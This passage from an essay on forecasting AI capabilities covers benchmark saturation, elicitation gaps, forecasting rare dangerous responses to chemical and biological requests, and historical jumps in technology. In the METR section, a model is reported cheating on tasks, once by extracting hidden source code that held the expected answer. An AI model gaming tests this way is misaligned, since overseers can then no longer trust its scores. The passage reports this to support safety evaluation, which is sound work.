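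Partial credit can reveal progress in models that would otherwise score zero. ExploitBench, another test that Epoch AI describes, uses 41 real weaknesses in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It awards a model up to 16 points for the stages between knowing about a weakness and being able to run arbitrary code. A model that never reaches the last stage can still improve from three points to ten, whereas exact-match scoring would give it zero both times.

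Some tasks have no such stages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for yes-or-no outcomes. They wanted to know whether a model that behaved safely in a small test would do something dangerous once users sent it far more requests. They estimated the probability of a dangerous response to each request, rather than sending each request once. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much higher, and those few often account for much of the risk.

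Let q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that q(n) approximately follows this formula, in which c and β are positive constants:

−ln q(n) = c × n^(−β)

The method fits the curve to the ten most dangerous requests in a small test and extends it to larger numbers of requests. In the table, −ln q halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

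| Number of requests | −ln q | Chance that the worst request gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who sent each of the first 100 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though the model would often fail on the worst of 100,000 requests.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

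Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method forecasts how one model will respond to more requests of the same kind, but not how the next model will respond or how attackers will adapt after failing. Its longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, while widely used models receive billions. Better estimates of the individual probabilities would help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to obtain them. A developer could also repeat the measurement on each new model and watch for a rise in the highest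 probabilities, which might begin well before a model first succeeded on an ordinary test.

### Tests that have become too easy

Tests also fail to show differences in ability between models that score near the maximum. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on several hacking benchmarks because both were close to full marks, and that newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap between them.

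METR has the same problem with its time horizons. It estimates each one by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR can place the 50% point on that curve accurately only if the test set includes enough tasks on which the model usually fails. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

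In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart. Cotra adds that METR has more often had to guess how long people need for the longest tasks.

When few tasks are hard enough, a handful of attempts can decide the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

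| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

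The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Predicting when an ability will arrive requires both the horizon and the doubling time, so an error of that size would shift the predicted date by about five months. That may matter little for a forecast ten years ahead but a great deal for a decision about the next model.

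When models reach the ceiling of a test, the remedy is a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

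Faisal reports that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a set of tasks extends to eight times the best model's horizon, newer models would catch up with it in less than eleven months. Replacing the set is expensive, since METR would have to pay several experts for a week or more each to time a single long task.

### The same model with better equipment

Even a test of the right difficulty measures a model together with its tools, instructions and budget. The difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with a better setup is called an elicitation gap. On the Odysseys web tasks, for example, doubling the step limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 32 points.

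Epoch AI's formula for expected scores gives a rough size for this gap. A new model would need to be about 7 points higher on the index to gain as much at the old step limit if Odysseys were as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 17 points higher if it were as shallow as WeirdML. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raising the step limit therefore had the same effect as a substantial part of the progress between those two models, and the index value of Claude Opus 4.6 would not have shown it.

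Evaluators try to narrow the gap before they record any scores. METR first tries a model on a small practice set, chooses tools that suit it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the main tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. Outside evaluators often have little time for this, while attackers may have months to improve their tools. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

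Higher spending can also be mistaken for a better model. Software companies reported many more serious weaknesses in their products after Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview, but the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using it. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if companies had spent as much on using those models.

Evaluators can show how a model's score depends on its budget by testing it at several budgets and publishing all the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, as it was on Odysseys, it is a lower limit on what the model can do. One set of tests may not be enough both to compare models and to judge danger, because a fair comparison requires equal budgets, while judging danger requires giving each model the best equipment an attacker could plausibly afford.

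### What general measures do well

An index can describe a model with a single number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analysed four measures of progress, including Epoch AI's own index, and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Because more than one measure shows the acceleration, it is less likely to have come from a flaw in one of them, but Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

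A strong correlation still leaves much unexplained. Suppose scores on a hacking test have a correlation of 0.9 with the index. Predictions of hacking scores based on the index would still have a typical error 44% as large as predictions made without it (√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44). Some of the correlation may also reflect only the passage of time, since any two abilities that improve over the years will be correlated across models from different years.

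General measures are better suited to questions about overall progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

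METR also turned to general measures when its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three incompatible results. It concluded from the long-term trend and the model's scores on other benchmarks that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research.

Developers could use loss in a similar way during training, to decide when to run more expensive tests of particular abilities. They would have to run these tests after quite small improvements in loss because, if the quantization model is right, an AI can gain many new skills while its loss falls only slightly.

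## How often technologies have jumped: a study of 37 trends

Even without a measure that can locate a dangerous ability in advance, a forecaster can ask how often technologies have jumped. AI Impacts (2015) began collecting historical cases to answer this question and revised the results until 2021. Its researchers wanted a starting estimate for AI that people could adjust using evidence about AI itself.

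### How the researchers found and measured jumps

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. According to AI Impacts, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for historical data on things people would naturally want to measure. A suggestion about the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, led them to data on pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They avoided measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these could jump for uninteresting reasons. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

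To decide whether a new record was a jump, the researchers fitted a trend to the earlier records. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and they preferred the exponential when in doubt. If progress sped up, they started a new trend at the third fast point. Two fast advances in a row could therefore both count as jumps, but they would compare later advances with the new, faster rate.

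The study then expressed each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, calling jumps below a hundred years moderate and those above large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. This condition excludes many apparent jumps, because a record can be far ahead of the best-fitting curve when the earlier data are sparse or erratic. For example, Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the fitted trend in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, but the study did not count it as a large robust jump.

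### Ten jumps of more than a century

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports results for 37 trends, although the summary statistics count 38. Ten events caused large robust jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 100 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
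| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
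| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a set of pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the fitted trend, but the trend was too unclear for the gap to be remarkable.

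Some of the ten had little practical effect. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it. But some very important inventions caused no robust jump. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin was in wide use. The printing press mainly sped up the growth of book production, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43.

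### Nuclear weapons by weight and by price

Explosives experts compare materials by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the material. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives rose from about 0.5 kilograms of TNT to about 2. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

A fourfold rise in a thousand years means one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or roughly 5,600 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and values and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. An exponential curve that leaves out gunpowder, the earliest explosive, still gives more than 3,000 years. On a straight line through the rounded figures above, the same rise would take about three million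 years. The size of the jump depends heavily on the curve, but all of these curves put it at thousands of years or more.

Price gives a different result. The researchers estimated the cost of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
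| Average of all atomic bombs built by 1946 | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The figure for an additional bomb is its cost, about $335 million, divided by 20,000 tons. The average is the roughly $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, divided by the combined power of nine bombs. On these estimates, early nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same power, and may have been much more expensive. The comparison is rough because the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear figures include more of the weapon, and because AI Impacts had too few early prices to fit a trend.

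The result fits Christiano's argument that progress should be smoothest in what people pay for. But price per ton leaves out much of the bomb's military importance. An aircraft can carry only a few tons, so explosive power per kilogram determines whether one aircraft can destroy a city. A government that tracked only the price of explosives would have had no warning that one aircraft would be able to do this.

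AI Impacts attributes the jump to the vast difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions, which explains why the first working bomb was thousands of times as powerful as TNT. Many people attribute it to the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction, where the reproduction factor passes 1, but the chain reaction helps explain why a bomb explodes or fails rather than the size of the jump.

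### Superconductors and particle accelerators

A superconductor conducts electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature then rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, and the leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

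In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. A year later a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, superconducted at 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate of progress, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so it counts as a jump of 140 years. Afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

The 1986 ceramic was a precursor, but its temperature was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace does not count that jump as robust because earlier progress had been uneven. The ceramic mattered because physicists had been working mainly with metal alloys, and a different kind of material had now passed the supposed limit. Specialists therefore had about a year's warning that the old limit might not hold, though anyone following only the record temperature would have seen a modest improvement.

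AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress in three measures of particle accelerators, which physicists use to drive particles to very high speeds. The measures were the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions, and the Lorentz factor, which describes how strongly an object's speed affects its time and length. The researchers fitted one exponential curve to each measure, but they calculated all three measures from the same chart, so the results are closer to one smooth trend than to three independent ones.

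### Which measures jump

The researchers sorted the trends by what each measured. A feature is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is closer to the main purpose. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Number of trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
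| Features of scientific or technical results | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

This somewhat supports the view that people improve things more smoothly when they try to improve them directly, but six performance trends is a very small sample. Only three trends in the study measured value after costs. None of them jumped, but Grace notes that they were hard to measure and that the researchers could have missed something.

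The pattern is also less reassuring about dangerous abilities than about useful ones. AI developers try to make models good at programming, and skill at breaking into computers may come with it. The Paris Gun's altitude was a similar by-product. The German army wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away, which required a shell to climb about 25 miles, when the previous altitude record was about one mile.

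Trends without a consistent shape were more likely to contain jumps. All ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential had at least one jump, compared with about half of the twenty that kept the same shape. This link may be partly circular, since a jump can change which curve fits best.

Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people surprised by one jump should prepare for further rapid gains instead of a return to the earlier pace.

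### What caused the jumps

In two of the ten cases, a technology improved for years before it could do the task being measured. Aeroplanes were getting faster, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner.

The same thing happened with missiles, and in their case physics fixed a minimum size for the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to go farther it has to start faster. If it launches at 45 degrees, and we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its speed over the ground is:

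speed = √(g × distance / 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a distance of 1,600 miles, the speed is about 3,500 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. In 1945 the fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. A missile with just enough range to cross would therefore be more than twenty times as fast, while one that fell slightly short would not change the record.

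Grace points out that someone following the range of rockets could have predicted this jump, though not from the record for crossing the Atlantic. This supports both camps in the AI debate, since the jump was real on the measure that mattered to people, but a smooth trend on a narrower measure could have been used to predict when it would come.

Other jumps depended on decisions about money and demand. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace suspects that armies could have built something like the Paris Gun earlier but had no use for it. Its shells carried little explosive, and the Germans wanted mainly to frighten Parisians. The second telegraph cable came eight years after the first, mostly because the businessman Cyrus Field could not find enough support for another attempt. A trend in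 technical performance cannot predict such decisions, though a trend in spending sometimes might.

The George Washington Bridge resulted from both demand and a new idea. A bridge to New York was unusually valuable at that location, and the designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long suspension decks could be much thinner than usual. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with about 60 times for most long suspension bridges.

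### Turning the count into a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens across similar cases, before considering what is special about a particular case. Grace found that about 32% of trends had at least one large robust jump. On average, the chance of such a jump was 0.1% per year for each trend, and 1.4% for each new data point. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

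Those figures lead to different forecasts. At a rate of 0.1% per year, a given measure of AI has about a 1% chance of a large jump within ten years. But if AI makes as much progress in those ten years as other technologies made in centuries, the yearly rate may be far too low. A forecaster might then do better to assume that about a seventh of AI's remaining progress will come in large jumps. The study can't show which assumption is right.

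These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases that seemed sudden. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere sought a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged each one, mostly after reading its Wikipedia entry, and thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%.

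Sempere's sample is less biased, but his judgements are more subjective. He acknowledged that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many. He also thought that AI Impacts' requirement for robust evidence excluded real but poorly documented jumps, such as the fall in European book prices after the arrival of printing.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven. That share is slightly more than the one-third Sempere had guessed, but the sample is tiny. The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories were very broad. Robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in robotics is weak evidence that any particular one will jump.

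The same problem affects AI. A participant in that discussion argued that no single measure of AI matters by itself, because a jump in any strategically important ability would be enough to cause trouble. Suppose there are fifty such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a large jump every year. The chance that at least one jumps within ten years is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(50 × 10) ≈ 39%

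Real abilities are not independent, because one new model may improve many of them together. The true figure would therefore be lower on these assumptions, but a single jump could affect several abilities at once.

Sempere guessed that AI as a whole has a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it is a technology that has one, a 2% chance per year. These numbers imply about a 5% chance within ten years. He set both above his historical estimates, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump, and said he had no principled method for the adjustment. Others in the discussion replied that GPT-3 had followed the existing trend in perplexity.

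A huge jump in spending on AI could still fall below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. One participant imagined a secret American AI project that had spent a trillion dollars when known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for AI was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase would be a jump of slightly under four years. A low rate of century-long jumps is therefore little reassurance about AI.

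The size of a jump can depend as much on the choice of trend as on the choice of technology. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fitted this growth and headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. Land speed records contain four jumps of more than ten years if the researchers divide the records into several trends, but none if they treat them as one linear trend. Forecasters have to make similar choices about AI, where progress has also sped up.

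### Does AI belong with the other technologies?

Only two of the study's trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. Neither contained a jump of ten years. In the contest, a network called AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace accepts that two cases are too few to show whether AI resembles other technologies.

In 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examined arguments that AI is a special case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. The researchers found none of the arguments convincing enough to expect a large jump, but they said the question was open and noted that many people who had studied it disagreed with them.

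One of these arguments is that smooth technical progress could cross a threshold where the payoff suddenly rises, as when a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. The researchers responded with the example of an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would know that customers would pay almost a hundred times as much for it, so they would spend heavily to develop it early. The first such gun would cost nearly as much as it was worth, so even if bullet speed jumped, value for money would not.

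The reply holds only if people know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending money. Gun makers could aim for 500 metres per second, but nobody knows what loss a model needs before it can take over a network. The reply also concerns value to buyers, but a product developed for ordinary customers could cross a threshold that matters only to attackers, without anyone having paid for the dangerous ability in advance.

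Another argument for a jump is that intelligence might rest on one simple idea, so whoever finds it will make most of the progress at once. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps have been rare, so anyone making this argument would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. The researchers respond similarly to the argument that AI could improve itself. Many processes feed on their own results, but few go fast enough or far enough to dominate the world, so a feedback loop alone is weak evidence. They would take the argument more seriously if a quantitative model showed very fast growth.

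AI Impacts also considered the ease of copying software, which could let a developer who has built one human-level AI soon run a great many. It compares this to a new audio player program, which can spread to millions of computers but replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying would greatly multiply the effect of a jump that had already happened, but it would not create one if the previous generation of AI was nearly as good and equally widespread.

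The researchers said they would expect more jumps in AI if there had recently been a substantial one on a measure people were already trying to improve. They had heard that the game-playing program AlphaZero was such a jump but had not investigated it. Their conclusion also relied on an "extremely low base rate" drawn from around five verified jumps. In 2020, after the study had grown to 37 trends, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The low base rate from 2018 is therefore the weakest part of the conclusion, but the replies to the individual arguments depend on it less.

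Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mainly about technical facts. They argue that the two sides often disagree about the history and future of technological change. A longer list of trends could improve the estimate of how often jumps happen, but researchers would still have to decide which past technologies AI resembles.

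A critic of Sempere's essay rejected the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress. The critic argued that with enough archives and hindsight, researchers can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched a number rise without understanding its importance, but the critic thought this would not have helped anyone else prepare. The critic proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, for example whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

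Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away this way. He counted wartime radar as a big jump, even though engineers had improved it through several versions, because it developed quickly and made German submarines much less effective.

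## Four disputed cases: the aeroplane, the reactor, Go and protein folding

In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano each used the aeroplane to support his own view. Christiano listed aeroplanes with computers, rockets and solar panels as technologies that developed gradually, and expected AI to do the same. Yudkowsky grouped the Wright brothers' first machine with the nuclear reactor, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as inventions that did much more than their precursors.

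Each of these four cases is documented well enough to ask what changed in kind, what underlying quantity was improving, who could have seen the change coming, and how long it took to have large effects. The two men picked them because they are memorable, so the cases cannot show how often such changes happen.

### The aeroplane

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the longest 852 feet in 59 seconds. For the first time, a machine carrying a person took off under its own power and stayed in the air under the pilot's control. Others had already achieved parts of this. In the 1890s Otto Lilienthal had glided about as far as the Wrights' longest flight, and in 1896 Samuel Langley had flown an unpiloted steam-driven model for over half a mile.

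Designers at the time calculated the lift of a wing with this formula:

lift = s × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and s is a constant for air pressure. The usual value of s was 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033, so the formula gave roughly 50% too much lift. The Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted far less than they had calculated, and in 1901 Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes. Their 1902 glider performed well in hundreds of flights, and it was the first that a pilot could control in all three directions of rotation.

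The brothers could then work out how powerful an engine they needed. Suppose an aircraft glides six metres forward for every metre it descends. If it has an engine that supplies a fraction f of the power needed for level flight, the distance it covers from a height h is:

distance = 6h / (1 − f)

From a height of three metres, it would travel 18 metres with no engine, 36 metres with half the power it needs, and 180 metres with nine-tenths. With all the power it needs, it would fly until the fuel ran out. The formula has the same form as the one for the average length of a chain reaction, and a series of underpowered aircraft would have given the same kind of warning, but nobody built such a series. The Wrights calculated that they needed about 8 horsepower and built an engine that gave about 12, so they crossed the threshold in one step.

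Engine power alone would have been a misleading guide. Langley's full-sized machine had an engine of about 50 horsepower, but it crashed into the Potomac on both launch attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers had the better forecast because they had also measured lift and learned to control a glider.

Yudkowsky says that the Wrights' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the 1903 machine. That is true of powered flight, although the 1902 glider already had most of what the later machine needed. Christiano replies that the aeroplane had to improve a great deal before it mattered, and that this is why so few people had been working on it. The aeroplane's later history supports him. In 1904 the Wrights' flights lasted up to five minutes, and in 1905 they flew 24 miles in about 39 minutes. The United States Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, and armies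 began to use aircraft in large numbers in 1914, eleven years after the first flight.

But many people missed this slow improvement. The Wrights avoided publicity while they looked for buyers, and many Europeans doubted their claims until Wilbur flew in France in 1908.

### The reactor

A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself only if its reproduction factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, reaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first achieved this on 2 December 1942 in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite bricks and lumps of uranium.

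To work, the pile had to be made of pure materials, because impurities absorb neutrons, and it had to be large, because neutrons escape through its surface. The physicists first tested the materials in smaller "exponential" piles, where the neutron density fell exponentially with distance from a source. From the rate of the fall, they could calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same material.

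Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the uranium oxide available at the end of 1941 gave a k of about 0.87. Purer oxide delivered from May 1942 gave about 0.98, and in July a still purer batch gave 1.007, the first value above 1. The physicist Arthur Compton, the project's director, had already predicted on 1 July that pure materials would give between 1.04 and 1.05 if the builders removed the air from the pile. The two main oxide lattices in the final pile had values of about 1.03 and 1.04, and a central section with uranium metal had about 1.07.

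The team still had to work out how large the pile needed to be. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This activity would rise towards infinity as the pile approached the threshold, which made it hard to extrapolate. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity (Fermi, 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). If k for the material had been exactly 1, this ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Because k was above 1, the ratio fell, and it would reach zero when the pile could sustain a reaction.

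The table gives some of Fermi's measurements. The last column, which is not in his report, shows where the ratio would reach zero on a straight line through that row's measurement and the one above it.

| Layers built | Activity at the centre | Fermi's ratio | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
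| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57. Even the crude forecast from layer 25, less than halfway up, was only eight layers too low. Each line predicted the threshold too early, so the errors were on the safe side.

Forecasts made before construction were rougher. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. The best estimate was much closer. The critical radius of a sphere is π/√B, where B is a property of the material that physicists could measure in small piles. Fermi's average of those measurements, 73.4 × 10⁻⁶ per square centimetre, implies a radius of about 367 centimetres, and the effective radius of the finished pile was 355 centimetres.

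Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, laid the last layer on 1 December. In the Nuclear Museum's *Herbert Anderson’s Interview (1965)*, he recalls that he could have pulled out the control rods and started the reaction himself, but had promised Fermi he would wait. He says there were "really no surprises at all" in the experiment, which he calls unusual.

The method has limits. Physicists who loaded a larger reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 1943 plotted the reciprocal of the foils' activity against a function of the amount of uranium. According to a recollection published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the graph could show that the next batch of uranium would not reach the threshold, but not how much more they would need after that. This was enough to load the reactor safely, but it would not have helped anyone plan a year ahead.

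#### After the threshold

With all its control strips removed, Chicago Pile-1 had a k of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every minute. The power grew so slowly because about 1% of the neutrons from fission come out late, some after as much as a minute. The prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, gave a k of only about 0.99 by themselves, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived.

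If the builders had overshot to a k of 1.02, the prompt neutrons alone would have given a k of about 1.01. With each round taking a thousandth of a second, the power would then have doubled in less than a tenth of a second. Fermi's team crossed the threshold gently because they approached it in small steps and knew where it was.

They ran the pile at half a watt on the first day and raised it to about 200 watts ten days later. At one doubling a minute, the increase would have taken about nine minutes, but they waited, and went no higher, because of the radiation around the building. Producing useful amounts of plutonium required much larger reactors with cooling and shielding, which the government built at Hanford in Washington State. The United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki in August 1945, two years and eight months after the first chain reaction.

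Yudkowsky says that a nearly critical pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, and that earlier nuclear systems produced little net power. He is right about their effects, since a pile at layer 54 had no more military value than one at layer 15. But the team had months of warning from the exponential piles, and they trusted it. The IAEA notes that before the experiment, the army had bought land at Oak Ridge, committed millions of dollars and begun negotiating contracts for production reactors.

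Almost nobody outside the project had this warning. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* recounts that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the controlled production of nuclear energy as "moonshine". By 1942 the measurements that would have shown he was wrong were secret.

### Go

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess, and for decades programs played it badly. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. The change in kind was that a program could now beat the best humans without a handicap.

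The underlying quantity in Go was playing strength, which people had measured for years. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap in strength. Christiano cites a 2014 graph that shows programs improving by about one stone a year since 1980. In 2012 the program Zen beat a top professional after starting with four extra stones, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected an even match in about 2016.

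That forecast looked worse by 2014, when a leading program, Crazy Stone, still received a four-stone handicap against a professional. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, guessed that a program might need another ten years to win without a handicap, but AlphaGo did so in two.

The size of AlphaGo's lead therefore depends on which programs it is compared with. DeepMind reported that a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which implies a lead of about 1,080 points under the Elo formula. Christiano puts the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year, which would make AlphaGo more than five years ahead of its rivals. But he also estimates that the version that beat Fan Hui was only four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, which is close to the old trend. Both can be true if the other programs had hardly improved since 2012.

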